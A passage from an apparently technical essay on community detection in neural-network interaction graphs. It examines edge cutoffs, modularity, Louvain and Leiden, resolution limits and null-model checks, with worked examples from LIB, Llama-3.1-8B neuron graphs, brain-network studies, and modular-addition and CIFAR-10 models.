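If *w* is as small as √ε, then *v* can move by a whole unit. For activations of ordinary size this is hardly a restriction, and the theory counts the link as absent. A stronger link narrows the allowed range by a factor of *w*/√ε. With several independent links, the ranges multiply, so the logarithms of the factors add up:

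$$\text{total constraint} = \sum_i \log\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

For example, let ε be 0.0001, so √ε is 0.01. In base-10 logarithms, a link of strength 1 counts as log 100 = 2, and a link of strength 0.1 counts as log 10 = 1. Two links of strength 0.1 therefore constrain the network as much as one link of strength 1. If we added the strengths instead, we would need ten of the weaker links.

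How much a weak link counts relative to a strong one depends on the cutoff, ε. If ε is 0.000001, a link of 1 counts as 3 and a link of 0.1 counts as 2, so two weak links constrain the network more than one strong link. If ε is 0.01, a link of 0.1 counts as 0. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question being studied. For instance, if one trains several copies of a network from different random starting points, ε could be about as large as the variation between them.

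### Gaps between the argument and the method

The sum of logarithms is correct only if the constraints are independent, which Bushnaq and colleagues say is rare. If module 2 reads the same quantity from two nodes, holding one steady also holds the other steady, but the formula counts both. This could happen often in a transformer, whose main pathway carries copies of the same information from layer to layer. The derivation also assumes that equally strong links remove about the same amount of freedom. The researchers offer the result as a rough first guess.

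A bigger gap is that the argument holds the weights between the modules fixed. Changing those weights as well might open up new freedoms, and we can't tell from the theory how many. So in most real problems, non-modular solutions may far outnumber modular ones, and the solution with the most freedom may not be modular. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have this advantage, but they can't rule it out.

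In practice, measured attributions replace the theory's weights *w*, and *e* replaces √ε. The theory has one term for each node that module 2 reads, which suggests adding up that node's weights before taking the logarithm. The LIB graphs instead take the logarithm of each edge separately. Suppose one node has ten edges of 0.1 into another module and √ε is 0.01. Adding the edges first gives 1, so the node counts as 2, but taking the logarithm of each edge gives a total of 10. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the logarithm to imitate node-connectivity, the number of nodes one would have to remove to separate two modules, but in this case taking it edge by edge exaggerates a connection that runs through a single node.

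Finally, the best division under the theory is the one with the smallest sum of logarithms between modules. Taken literally, this would put the whole network in one module, making the sum zero. Bushnaq and colleagues instead maximise modularity. This also penalises weight between communities, but it rewards dividing the graph into several communities of similar size, a reward that the argument about freedom doesn't support.

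### The worked example after rescaling

We can see the effect of the logarithm on the two-layer graph from the previous section, where edges inside the two blocks weigh 9 and edges between them weigh 1. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because multiplying every edge by the same number leaves modularity unchanged. With natural logarithms, the results are:

| Edge weights | Edge inside a block | Edge between blocks | Modularity of the two blocks |
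|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 9 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Rescaled, *e* = 0.1 | 4.50 | 2.30 | 0.16 |
| Rescaled, *e* = 0.5 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Rescaled, *e* = 1 | 2.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

For *e* = 0.5, the edges inside the blocks have 2.89/(2.89 + 0.69) = 0.81 of the weight, and subtracting the 0.50 expected by chance gives a score of 0.31. For *e* = 1, the edges between the blocks vanish and the blocks get the highest possible score. This is odd because *e* is supposed to be the size of the smallest edge that the network needs, yet an edge of exactly that size gets a weight of zero even though it passes the ablation test.

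The same network can therefore score from 0.16 to 0.50 depending on *e*, which depends on how much accuracy we are willing to lose. A modularity score from a rescaled graph means little unless we know *e*, and we can't compare it with the typical scores of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan reported for other kinds of network.

The choice of *e* can also change the communities. With a resolution parameter of 0.5, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for one of their graphs, leaving the example undivided scores 0.50. Splitting it into the two blocks scores 0.56 if *e* is 0.5 but 0.41 if *e* is 0.1. A single community scores higher than the two blocks when *e* is below 1/3.

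The theory's own criterion can give a third answer. If we ask for two modules, it chooses the split with the smallest sum of logarithms between them. For *e* = 0.5, this sum is 5.5 for separating the blocks and 7.2 for cutting off a single node, so the criterion separates the blocks. For *e* = 0.1, the sums are 18.4 and 13.6, so it cuts off a single node, while modularity at its usual resolution of 1 would still separate the blocks.

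### Cutoffs for joint counts

An edge that only records how often two neurons matter on the same prompts cannot be ablated, so its cutoff has to come from statistics instead of an ablation test. Shilov and colleagues keep an edge in their graph of Llama-3.1-8B only if the two neurons were both among the top five in their layers on at least five prompts, and if this count has a z-score of at least 8.

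The two conditions apply to different kinds of pair. With the same approximation as before, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, the cutoff of 8 works out as follows:

| Expected by chance | Count needed for a z-score of 8 | Count needed in practice | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 36 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 102,530 | 102,530 | 1.03 |

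For rare pairs, a single coincidence is enough to pass the z-score test, so the minimum count determines whether they get an edge. The minimum count is the stricter test when the expected count is below about 0.34. With ten million prompts, this applies to pairs of neurons that each make the top five on fewer than about 1,800 prompts. For very common pairs, 3% more coincidences than expected is enough to get an edge.

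The graph needs a higher z-score cutoff than the 2 or 3 that many sciences accept, because it has so many pairs of neurons. Its 30 layers have 430,080 neurons, which form about 92 billion pairs. If all neurons made the top five equally often and independently, each pair would coincide on about 1.2 prompts by chance. About 750 million pairs would then get an edge by accident with a cutoff of 3, compared with about 7,000 with a cutoff of 8, which is too few to create many false communities among so many neurons. The actual number will be different, since some neurons matter far more often than others.

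Z-scores grow with the number of prompts, so weaker relationships pass the threshold in a larger dataset. If the dataset had one million prompts instead of ten million, the pair in the middle row would have to coincide nine times as often as chance to pass, up from 3.6 times.

After applying the cutoff, Shilov and colleagues keep the z-scores as edge weights and search for communities with the Constant Potts Model, whose resolution parameter is in the same units. They set this parameter to 32 or higher, so a community needs an average z-score above 32 across all its pairs. An edge that barely passes the cutoff of 8 will usually count against putting its two neurons in the same community, so raising the cutoff to 10, for example, would probably change the communities little.

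### Neurons that are always on

Some neurons matter on so many prompts that they have edges to almost every other neuron. Shilov and colleagues call a neuron "always on" if it is in the top five of its layer on more than 20% of prompts, and they found and removed 17. The z-score corrects for how common a neuron is, but with so much data even a weak association passes the threshold. Suppose an always-on neuron is selected on two million of the ten million prompts and another neuron on 10,000. By chance, both would be selected on 2,000 prompts, and 2,358, which is 18% more, is enough for an edge.

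They remove always-on neurons only after the algorithm has divided the graph, so these neurons can still influence the division. For example, suppose neurons A and B each have an edge of 100 to an always-on neuron but no edge to each other. With a resolution parameter of 32, putting all three in one community scores 200 − 3 × 32 = 104, while joining only A to the always-on neuron scores 100 − 32 = 68, so the algorithm puts all three together. Removing the always-on neuron then leaves A and B in the same community with no edge between them. Removing it before the division would prevent this.

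Shilov and colleagues also keep the always-on neurons active when they test whether a community is sufficient. In the six layers of the community for words after "an", four always-on neurons stay active along with the six members. A community that passes is therefore sufficient only in combination with the always-on neurons. To make sure that the always-on neurons aren't sufficient by themselves, the researchers also check that the prediction changes when only those neurons remain active in those layers.

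### Lessons from brain networks

Neuroscientists have dealt with the same problem for longer. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain, and researchers build graphs by correlating the signals from different regions over time. They usually delete the weak correlations, which are the most affected by noise. *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, by Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015), explains that false edges distort the apparent structure of the graph, but that choosing a threshold to remove them often depends on prior assumptions, which also change the structure.

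In *Graph Analysis and Modularity of Brain Functional Connectivity Networks*, Bordier, Nicolini and Bifone (2017) looked for the threshold that recovers communities best. They simulated brain-like networks of 600 nodes with known communities, removed more and more of the weakest edges, and at each step compared the communities found by three algorithms with the true ones. When the data were noisy, removing weak edges improved recovery at first, because most of them were accidental, and then worsened it as real connections were removed too. All three algorithms did best near the *percolation threshold*, the highest cutoff that doesn't break up the largest connected piece of the graph.

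Without noise, there was no such initial gain, and going past the percolation threshold made the results worse. The noiseless result may be the better guide for a neural network measured on millions of inputs, where sampling noise is small. However, the simulated graphs were already sparse, unlike most interaction graphs. In the two-layer example, the percolation rule would keep the edges between the blocks, since only they connect the blocks, and modularity would stay at 0.40.

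Bordier and colleagues also varied the threshold on real scans from 27 volunteers, with 638 brain regions as nodes. At a low threshold, one large community contained the areas for movement, touch, hearing and vision. At the percolation threshold, it split into a visual community and one for movement and touch. At a higher threshold, some regions left the movement and touch community and merged with regions from other communities. Raising the threshold can therefore both split communities and group nodes that were previously in different ones, which makes it risky to interpret communities found at a single threshold.

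Another choice is between an *absolute* threshold, such as keeping correlations above 0.3, and a *proportional* one, such as keeping the strongest 15% of edges. Hallquist and Hillary (2018), in *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, reviewed 106 studies and found that 53 used only absolute thresholds, 36 used only proportional ones and 7 used both. An absolute threshold leaves more edges in a brain whose correlations are stronger overall, and many graph measures depend on the number of edges. *Connectome disruptions after hypoxic-ischaemic injury associate with consciousness disorder severity* (2026) repeated its analysis with a proportional threshold because an absolute one had produced denser graphs for healthy people than for patients.

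But a proportional threshold can also create differences between groups. Hallquist and Hillary simulated 50 patients and 50 healthy controls, and repeated this 100 times. In the patients, they made three nodes much more strongly connected and three others very slightly less connected, too little for the difference to be statistically significant. With a proportional threshold, the three slightly less connected nodes appeared to have clearly lost connections, with an average difference of 6.5 standard errors, where about 2 is enough for significance. With an absolute threshold, the difference was 1.75 standard errors. It also wasn't significant when they kept all the edges with their weights.

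A proportional threshold fixes the total number of edges, so when some nodes gain edges, others have to lose them. The edges lost are the ones that were only just strong enough to be included. Hallquist and Hillary call this "whack-a-node", after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Many researchers try several thresholds. *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* (2026) uses proportional thresholds from 10% to 25%, on the grounds that there is no agreement on the best one. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks* (2025) also uses a range, and cites earlier reports that changing the threshold can reverse the direction of a significant difference. Trying a range shows whether a result depends on one cutoff, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the cutoffs share.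 In Hallquist and Hillary's simulation, the false differences appeared at every density.

Thresholds can also delete negative correlations unintentionally. Of the 106 studies that Hallquist and Hillary reviewed, 23 discarded negative edges, 10 used their absolute values and 61 didn't make clear how they handled them. The same deletion can happen in a graph of correlated neurons, where a cutoff of 0.3 removes a correlation of −0.9 unless one takes absolute values first.

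Shilov and colleagues keep the top five neurons in each layer, which works much like a proportional threshold. On every prompt, this rule records five neurons per layer, even if no neuron in the layer matters much or if 20 do. If one mechanism has the five most influential neurons in a layer, the rule records none of that layer's neurons from a second mechanism active on the same prompt. The data would then show the two mechanisms active together less often than they really are, so the graph could make them look more separate than they are.

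## Searching for communities and checking that they are real

Once we have the edges and a score, we need to find a division that scores well. Trying every division works only for tiny graphs, because eight nodes can be divided into groups in 4,140 ways and twenty nodes in about 52 trillion. Practical algorithms therefore start from a poor division and improve it in small steps. We then need to check that the communities they find reflect structure in the graph and aren't just a product of the search.

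### The Louvain algorithm

The Louvain algorithm, published in 2008, can maximise modularity or a similar score:

1. Put every node in a community of its own.
2. Visit the nodes one at a time and move each to the community that raises the score most. Continue until no single move raises it.
3. Turn each community into one node of a smaller graph, adding up the edge weights between communities, and repeat step 2 on that graph.

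The algorithm stops when no move raises the score. In the two-layer graph from earlier, edges inside the two blocks weigh 9, edges between them weigh 1, and the expected weight between any two nodes is 2.5. If node 1 joins node 5, their edge exceeds the expected weight by 6.5, which raises modularity by 6.5/80 = 0.08. If node 2 then joined them, the gain would be only (9 − 5)/80 = 0.05, because it has an edge only to node 5 while its expected weight to the two nodes totals 5. Node 2 joins node 6 instead, which gains 0.08. Nodes 3 and 4 pair up with nodes 7 and 8 in the same way. The score is now 0.20, and no single move raises it.

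In the smaller graph, each pair is one node with a strength of 40. Two pairs from the same block have 18 units of weight between them, compared with an expected 10, so merging them gains 8/80 = 0.10. Doing this in both blocks leaves two communities, which match the blocks and score 0.40. Merging these two would lower the score to 0, so the algorithm stops.

### How Leiden repairs Louvain

Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that Louvain can return communities whose parts have no connection to each other. Suppose a community consists of two trios, nodes 1, 2 and 3 and nodes 4, 5 and 6, and node 0, which is the only link between them. Node 0 also has many edges to the rest of the graph, and Louvain moves it to another community when that raises the score. This leaves the two trios in one community with no link between them. Splitting them would raise the score,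 but Louvain moves only one node at a time, and moving any of the six nodes away from its two neighbours may lower the score. Step 3 then turns the whole community into a single node, which Louvain cannot split.

Running Louvain again from its own result makes this worse, because it moves more of these bridging nodes. Traag and colleagues tested six large networks, including web pages, citations and Amazon products. Up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected, and up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that a further search could split them and raise the score.

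The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement phase between steps 2 and 3. Within each community, it puts every node on its own again and merges nodes into smaller groups, but only if they are well connected to the rest of the community. It picks at random among the mergers that raise the score, favouring those that raise it more. The smaller groups become the nodes of the next graph, where those from the same community start out together. In the example, each trio would become at least one node of its own, so the next round could separate the trios.

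Leiden guarantees that every community is connected. If we run it repeatedly, starting each run from the previous result, it also converges to a division where moving any subset of a community elsewhere can't raise the score. But in tests by Traag and colleagues, Leiden's first run produced more communities that were badly connected than Louvain's first run did, and Leiden did better only from the second run onwards. On the citation network, it needed over 750 runs on average before a run left the division unchanged.

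The guarantee no longer holds if someone removes nodes after the division, as Shilov and colleagues did with their always-on neurons.

### Small communities in large graphs

Even a perfect search for the highest modularity can give the wrong communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, considered a ring of groups with five nodes each. Edges connect every pair of nodes within a group, and a single edge joins each group to the next. The groups are obvious, but if there are 30 of them, merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives a higher modularity than keeping them separate.

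Merging two communities raises modularity if the weight between them is greater than expected. Each group has ten internal edges and two external ones, so its strength is 22. With *n* groups there are 11*n* edges, and the expected weight between two groups is 22 × 22/(22*n*) = 22/*n*. The actual weight between neighbours is always 1:

| Number of groups | Expected weight between neighbours | Modularity, groups separate | Modularity, groups in pairs |
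|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.809 | 0.755 |
| 22 | 1 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.876 | 0.888 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

The groups themselves stay the same as the ring grows, but once there are more than 66 of them, merging them in threes gives a higher modularity score than merging them in pairs, according to a formula in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009).

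In a graph with *L* unweighted edges, two communities joined by a single edge, each with one more edge to the rest of the graph, will merge if each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal edges. Communities with more edges between them can merge at much larger sizes, up to *L*/4 internal edges each. Fortunato and Barthélemy therefore recommend searching again inside every community. When they did this for the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, 4 communities became 15, and in a network of yeast genes, 9 became 57. They warn that this isn't a safe way to find the true groups, because it ignores the edges between the original communities.

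These limits don't apply directly to weighted graphs. Good and colleagues took the same kind of groups but spread each group's two units of external weight evenly over all the other groups. With 30 groups, the weight between any two is 2/29, or about 0.07, well below the expected 0.73, so merging never raises the score. A dense interaction graph may resemble this case, but thresholding could make it more like the ring if it deletes the thinly spread weight and leaves a few strong edges between groups.

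The Constant Potts Model avoids the resolution limit, but Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proved in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* that few methods do. According to *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014), any score for a whole division of a network into non-nested groups has either a resolution limit or a resolution parameter that the user must set.

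### Varying the resolution

Raising modularity's resolution parameter γ can keep small communities apart. In the ring of 30 groups, merging two neighbours lowers modularity for any γ above 1/0.73 = 1.36. But a single γ may not suit every part of a graph. *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (Xiang and Hu, 2011) showed that, as γ rises, large communities can break up before small ones become visible.

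For example, suppose a graph has one group of 40 nodes and two groups of five, with an edge between every two nodes in the same group and one edge between each pair of groups. The graph has 803 edges. The expected weight between the small groups is 22 × 22/1,606 = 0.30, so they separate only when γ is above 3.3. The two halves of the large group are joined by 400 edges, compared with an expected 380, so cutting it in half raises the score as soon as γ is above 1.05, and no value of γ gives all three groups.

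We can instead search at several resolutions and keep the communities from all of them. Shilov and colleagues did this with the Constant Potts Model, using 14 values of γ from 0.25 to 2,048. They counted the prompts for which at least one community passed their ablation tests:

| Values of γ | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Best single value (256) | 5.74% |
| Best two (128 and 512) | 8.13% |
| Best three (128, 256 and 512) | 9.03% |
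| Best six (32 to 1,024) | 10.28% |
| All 14 | 10.37% |

Adding a resolution cannot lower the coverage, because it only adds communities that might pass. Going from one resolution to six nearly doubled the coverage, but the other eight added only 0.09 percentage points. Very low resolutions may have added little because they give large communities, and the study discarded any with more than 128 neurons.

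The researchers chose the six values using the same held-out prompts they measured coverage on, which could have made the result look better than it was. When they chose again using only the prompts they had built the graph from, they got the same six values.

Searching only at γ = 256 would have found communities for little more than half of the prompts that the full sweep covered. Choosing the resolution with the highest modularity would not solve this, because lowering γ subtracts less expected weight and so always raises the modularity of a fixed division.

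### Many divisions with almost the same score

Suppose a graph has 20 groups of equal size with very few edges between them. The division into 20 communities has the highest modularity, but merging two of the groups lowers the score by at most 2/20² = 0.005. A search could easily stop at one of these merged divisions, and the score would not reveal the error.

Good and colleagues counted the alternative divisions. If the 20 groups form a chain, with one edge between each group and the next, we can cut or keep each of the 19 connecting edges, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 divisions. There are more if the groups have more connections. Not all of these divisions score well, since keeping every edge puts all the nodes together and scores 0. But 19 merge only one pair of neighbours, and 171 keep two connecting edges and score at most 0.015 below the best. The penalty for merging two groups shrinks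 as the number of groups grows, so a graph with more groups has more near-equal divisions, and the best one is harder to find.

In three real networks of chemical reactions in cells, Good and colleagues found that high-scoring divisions could differ in the sizes of the communities and in which nodes belonged to the largest ones. So two algorithms that reach nearly the same modularity may have found different communities.

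The simplest check is to repeat the search with different random seeds, because the seed can change the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes, which can change the final division. Wang did this for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using edges that come from the model's weights, not from data. Wang selected unusually strong connections, kept the largest connected piece, which had 133 heads and 717 edges, and ran Louvain on it with ten seeds.

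Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six. Modularity ranged only from 0.264 to 0.285. Wang compared the divisions using the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how well two divisions agree on whether each pair of heads belongs in the same community. It is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. The other nine divisions had an average score of 0.84 when compared with the first, and the lowest score was 0.67. The broad division is therefore fairly stable, but some heads change communities from run to run.

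Some groupings of heads can be more stable across runs than the division as a whole. GPT-2's five main *induction heads*, which help it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, were in the same community in all ten runs. Two of three *name-mover heads*, which copy names from earlier in a sentence, were also in that community every time, and the third never was. Researchers need more than one run to distinguish such stable memberships from accidental ones.

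It also helps to know how stable the divisions of a graph without real groups would be. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) compared divisions with nearly equal scores in brain networks and in matching random networks. The brain networks' divisions were much more alike than the random networks' divisions, but still differed substantially. Methods that discarded much of the information in the edge weights gave many more such divisions, which is another reason to be careful with thresholds.

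Repeating the search with different seeds tests only the search, because every run uses the same edges. To test the measurements as well, one can split the prompts in half, build a graph from each half and compare the communities. This check matters for interaction graphs because their communities are sensitive to the data used to build the graph, as Shilov and colleagues found.

### Combining runs into a consensus

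We can combine many runs instead of picking one. For every pair of nodes, we compute the share of runs that put them in the same community, and use these shares as edge weights in a new graph. If A and B are together in all ten runs, and B and C in six, the edge between A and B has weight 1 and the edge between B and C has weight 0.6. Clustering the new graph gives a *consensus* division, and the weights show how certain each membership is. A graph can have many divisions with nearly equal scores, and Good and colleagues suggest combining them as one way to deal with this.

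A consensus can also combine different resolutions. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) did this for graphs of three models from the Llama 2 family. Each node in these graphs is a whole component of the model, and nodes are joined when they matter for similar skills. The researchers ran Louvain at several resolutions and combined the results with average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are most similar on average.

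Averaging removes errors specific to individual runs, but not errors that all the runs share. If every run merges two small communities because of the resolution limit, the consensus will merge them too.

### High scores in random graphs

A graph can have high modularity without having any communities. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring, each with an edge only to its two neighbours. Every position in the ring is equivalent, so there are no natural groups. But if we cut the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes, 90 of the 100 edges are inside the arcs and each arc has a tenth of the edge ends, so modularity is 0.90 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.80. This is above Newman and Girvan's typical range of 0.3 to 0.7.

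In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed that random graphs have modularity too. In any particular random graph, some groups of nodes happen to have more edges among themselves than expected, and a search over a huge number of divisions will find these groups and use them to raise the modularity. The problem is worse in sparse graphs, because when the expected weight between two groups is well below one edge, a single chance edge already looks surprising.

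We should therefore compare the score with the scores of randomised versions of the same graph. For a layered graph, the randomised versions should keep the layers and the strength of every node. One way to do this is to pick two nodes in one layer and two in the next, and shift weight among the four edges between them. In the two-layer example, the edges from nodes 1 and 3 to nodes 5 and 7 have these weights:

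| | Node 5 | Node 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Node 3 | 1 | 9 |

If we subtract 4 from each 9 and add 4 to each 1, all four edges weigh 5, and every node still has a strength of 20. Repeating this many times with random nodes and random amounts, without letting any weight fall below zero, destroys the blocks but leaves the strengths unchanged. In a sparse graph, this would create many new edges, so swapping the ends of whole edges is better. Swapping keeps the number of edges at every node the same, but it keeps all the strengths the same only if the swapped edges have equal weights.

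We then run the same search, with the same number of seeds, on each randomised graph. Without any real grouping, the real graph would score higher than all of 99 randomised ones only about 1 time in 100. The randomised graphs should keep the layers because cutting a deep network by depth raises ordinary modularity. Their scores then include the same increase, so it doesn't count as evidence of communities.

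Wang's scores of about 0.28 are slightly below Newman and Girvan's range, and a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 edges might score about as high. Stability across seeds is some further evidence of structure, but to weigh it we would need to know how stable the divisions of randomised graphs are.

If a graph scores higher than randomised graphs, its edges are grouped more than the strengths and layers explain. This grouping could come from the architecture or the data rather than from training, so testing whether training produced it requires comparing the trained network with untrained copies, as Lange and colleagues did for their digit classifiers.

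### Nodes that belong to more than one community

Louvain and Leiden put every node in exactly one community, even if it takes part in several functions. For example, suppose neuron N works with three A neurons on one task and three B neurons on another. Every edge among N and the A neurons weighs 100, every edge among N and the B neurons weighs 80, and there are no edges between the A and B neurons. With the Constant Potts Model and γ = 32, the possible divisions score as follows:

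| Division | Score |
|---|---|
| N with the A neurons, B neurons separate | 552 |
| N with the B neurons, A neurons separate | 492 |
| All seven together | 408 |

The algorithm puts N with the A neurons. If the second task needs N, the three B neurons may fail a sufficiency test, even though the search found most of the mechanism. Ablating the A community would also hurt performance on both tasks, so its effect would look less specific than it should.

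Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Keeping communities from several resolutions gives some overlap, since the same neuron can be in different communities at different values of γ. But this doesn't help much in the example, because no value of γ puts N with just the B neurons. When γ is below 20, all seven neurons form one community, and at higher values N is either with the A neurons or alone.

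Overlapping methods let a node belong to several communities. Some group the edges instead of the nodes. N's edges to the A neurons would then go in one group and its edges to the B neurons in another, so N would belong to both. Others give each node a degree of membership in every community, for instance 0.55 in one and 0.45 in the other.

This freedom also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the data. With two communities, each node has two possible assignments if it can belong to only one, and three if it can belong to both. For 100 nodes, this raises the number of possible assignments from 2¹⁰⁰ to 3¹⁰⁰, a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. An overlapping method therefore needs the same comparison with randomised graphs, with that method applied to both the real and the randomised graphs. Choosing better nodes may also avoid some of the overlap. If N is polysemantic and we can replace it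 with two features, one for each task, an ordinary division can put each feature in its own community. But if both tasks use the same feature, no change of nodes will separate them, and only an overlapping method can represent both groups in full.

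## Comparing communities with known functions

A division of a network into modules can beat chance and come out the same in every run without matching anything the network does. Researchers can check for a match by using a network whose workings they already know. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in 2024 with their LIB graphs, starting with a small transformer that adds numbers. They then tried an image classifier and two language models, whose internal parts nobody knew in advance.

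### How a transformer adds on a clock face

Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. In 2023, researchers worked out how a small transformer learns to do this. The transformer turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and gets the answer from their sum.

The angle for a number *x* is 2π*kx*/113, where the whole number *k* is the *frequency*. With *k* = 1, the clock hand goes round once as *x* runs through all 113 values, and with *k* = 49 it goes round 49 times. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and adds angles with the formula

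$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores every possible answer *a* by

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(x+y-a)}{113}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the frequencies the network uses. For the right answer every term is 1, the highest possible value.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely win. If all frequencies count equally, the scores are:

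| Frequencies used | Score of the right answer | Score of the best wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 0.998 (off by 30) | 0.002 |
| 36 and 38 | 2 | 1.960 (off by 3) | 0.040 |
| 36, 38 and 49 | 3 | 2.477 (off by 9) | 0.523 |

An answer that is off by 30 looks almost right at frequency 49 because 49 × 30 = 1,470, which is one more than 13 × 113. The error can be detected at the other frequencies, which is why trained networks tend to use several.

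Each frequency should form its own module. To add two angles, the network has to multiply the cosine for *x* by the cosine for *y* at the same frequency, and likewise for the sines. Multiplying a cosine at frequency 49 by one at frequency 38 doesn't help compute the sum. So the features for each frequency, usually a cosine and a sine, should interact mostly with each other until the last step, when the network adds up the scores.

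Other work on this task mostly supports that expectation. In one network, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found a cluster of neurons for each of the frequencies 35, 25 and 8, but also a fourth cluster that mixed several multiples of 7. Researchers disagree about whether some of these networks run a different algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that they all run the same one, and it also studies the neurons behind each representation as a group.

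### Communities and frequencies

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five copies of a one-layer transformer from different random seeds, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. All five learned to answer every sum correctly, including those left out of training. To label a LIB feature, the researchers computed its activation on every sum and used a Fourier transform to split it into waves. The label lists how much of the feature's variance each frequency explains, which might be 70% for frequency 7 and 30% for frequency 31.

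In the best of the five networks, the communities mostly separated the three most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The authors say they cherry-picked this network because its graph was the simplest. They also tuned the resolution parameter for it, from the default of 1 to 0.5. The communities in the other four networks were less clear-cut, and the authors conclude that the method doesn't find the modules reliably.

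Even the good result is hard to weigh because the paper judges the match by eye. One could instead calculate how often a match this close would happen by chance. For example, Wang found GPT-2's five induction heads together in every run. The main division had communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, so five heads picked at random would all land in the same community about once in 440 tries. Heads in nearby layers may end up together for other reasons, so the true chance is probably higher. For the LIB graphs, a fair calculation would also have to account for all five networks and every resolution tried.

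Mixed features may explain some of the trouble. The researchers counted how many of the ten most important features in each of three layers were nearly pure, meaning that a single wave explained over 90% of the variance:

| Seed | Nearly pure LIB features, out of 30 | Nearly pure principal components, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 |

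About half of the leading LIB features were mixed, and apart from seed 4, LIB did no better than principal components (PCA). A feature that mixes frequencies 49 and 38 has edges to both groups, which makes them harder to separate. The count may overstate the problem, since two different waves of the same frequency can also make a feature fail the test. Mixing also matters less near the output, where the network combines the frequencies anyway.

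Seed 4 also shows a different kind of failure. LIB feature 21, between the attention and MLP layers, seems to have incoming edges but no outgoing ones, and LIB is supposed to drop such dead ends. If any of the feature's edges survive the cutoff, the algorithm will put it in a community, although removing it should change nothing. The authors checked the first 25 features of this layer by hand in all five networks and found 3 apparent dead ends with LIB and 14 with PCA, though they warn that the check is rough.

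LIB's graphs were sparse. In the network with seed 0, 133 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer were enough for 99.9% accuracy, out of up to 16,384 possible edges across each layer. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks across the attention layer, but in only three across the MLP layer.

The researchers ablated features and edges but report no test of removing a whole community. The scripts listed in their code library, *rib (LIB)*, also ablate only directions and edges. Removing a community would have been informative because the algorithm implies a specific result. In the idealised table above, removing frequency 49 shrinks the gap from 0.523 to 0.040, and the closest wrong answers become those that are off by 3. The right answer still scores highest, so accuracy might not change. The test would therefore need to check whether the probabilities of answers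 off by 3 increase the most.

### Animals and vehicles

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers reached 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy, not far above the 41% of a simple statistical model applied directly to the pixels, so they probably relied on crude cues such as colour and brightness.

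These networks had very sparse graphs. Keeping only 25 edges between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, even though there are 3,600 possible edges between the two hidden layers. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA for every layer and every seed.

The researchers noticed a path of unusually strong edges in the graph, with one feature in each layer, and found that these features distinguish animals from vehicles. (The paper counts five classes of each, but CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes.) The last layer's feature alone correctly ranks a randomly chosen animal photo against a randomly chosen vehicle photo 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

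The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the feature's variance. The rest could have been noise or a second function. To find out which, the researchers set the feature on every photo to its average value for the photo's true category. This would have destroyed any second function, but accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

Some improvement was expected, because the correction gives the network part of the answer, but we can estimate how large it should be. The network gets the category right 88.2% of the time, and it can hardly name the right class when it has the wrong category. So when it has the right category, it names the right class about 47.6/88.2 = 54% of the time. If the correction fixed every category error and did nothing else, accuracy should rise to about 54%, assuming the corrected photos are no harder than the others. Accuracy rose to almost exactly that level, which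 is strong evidence that the researchers understood the feature.

The experiment is weaker evidence for community detection, because the researchers found the path by looking at the thickest edges, and the paper doesn't report whether the Leiden algorithm put the path's features in one community. The experiment supports LIB's choice of features and its way of measuring edges, both of which come before any search for communities.

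### Dense graphs in language models

The method worked much less well on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in a layer before the loss rose by 0.1. With 768 features on each side, that still leaves about 29,000 to 118,000 edges, or an average of 38 to 154 per feature.

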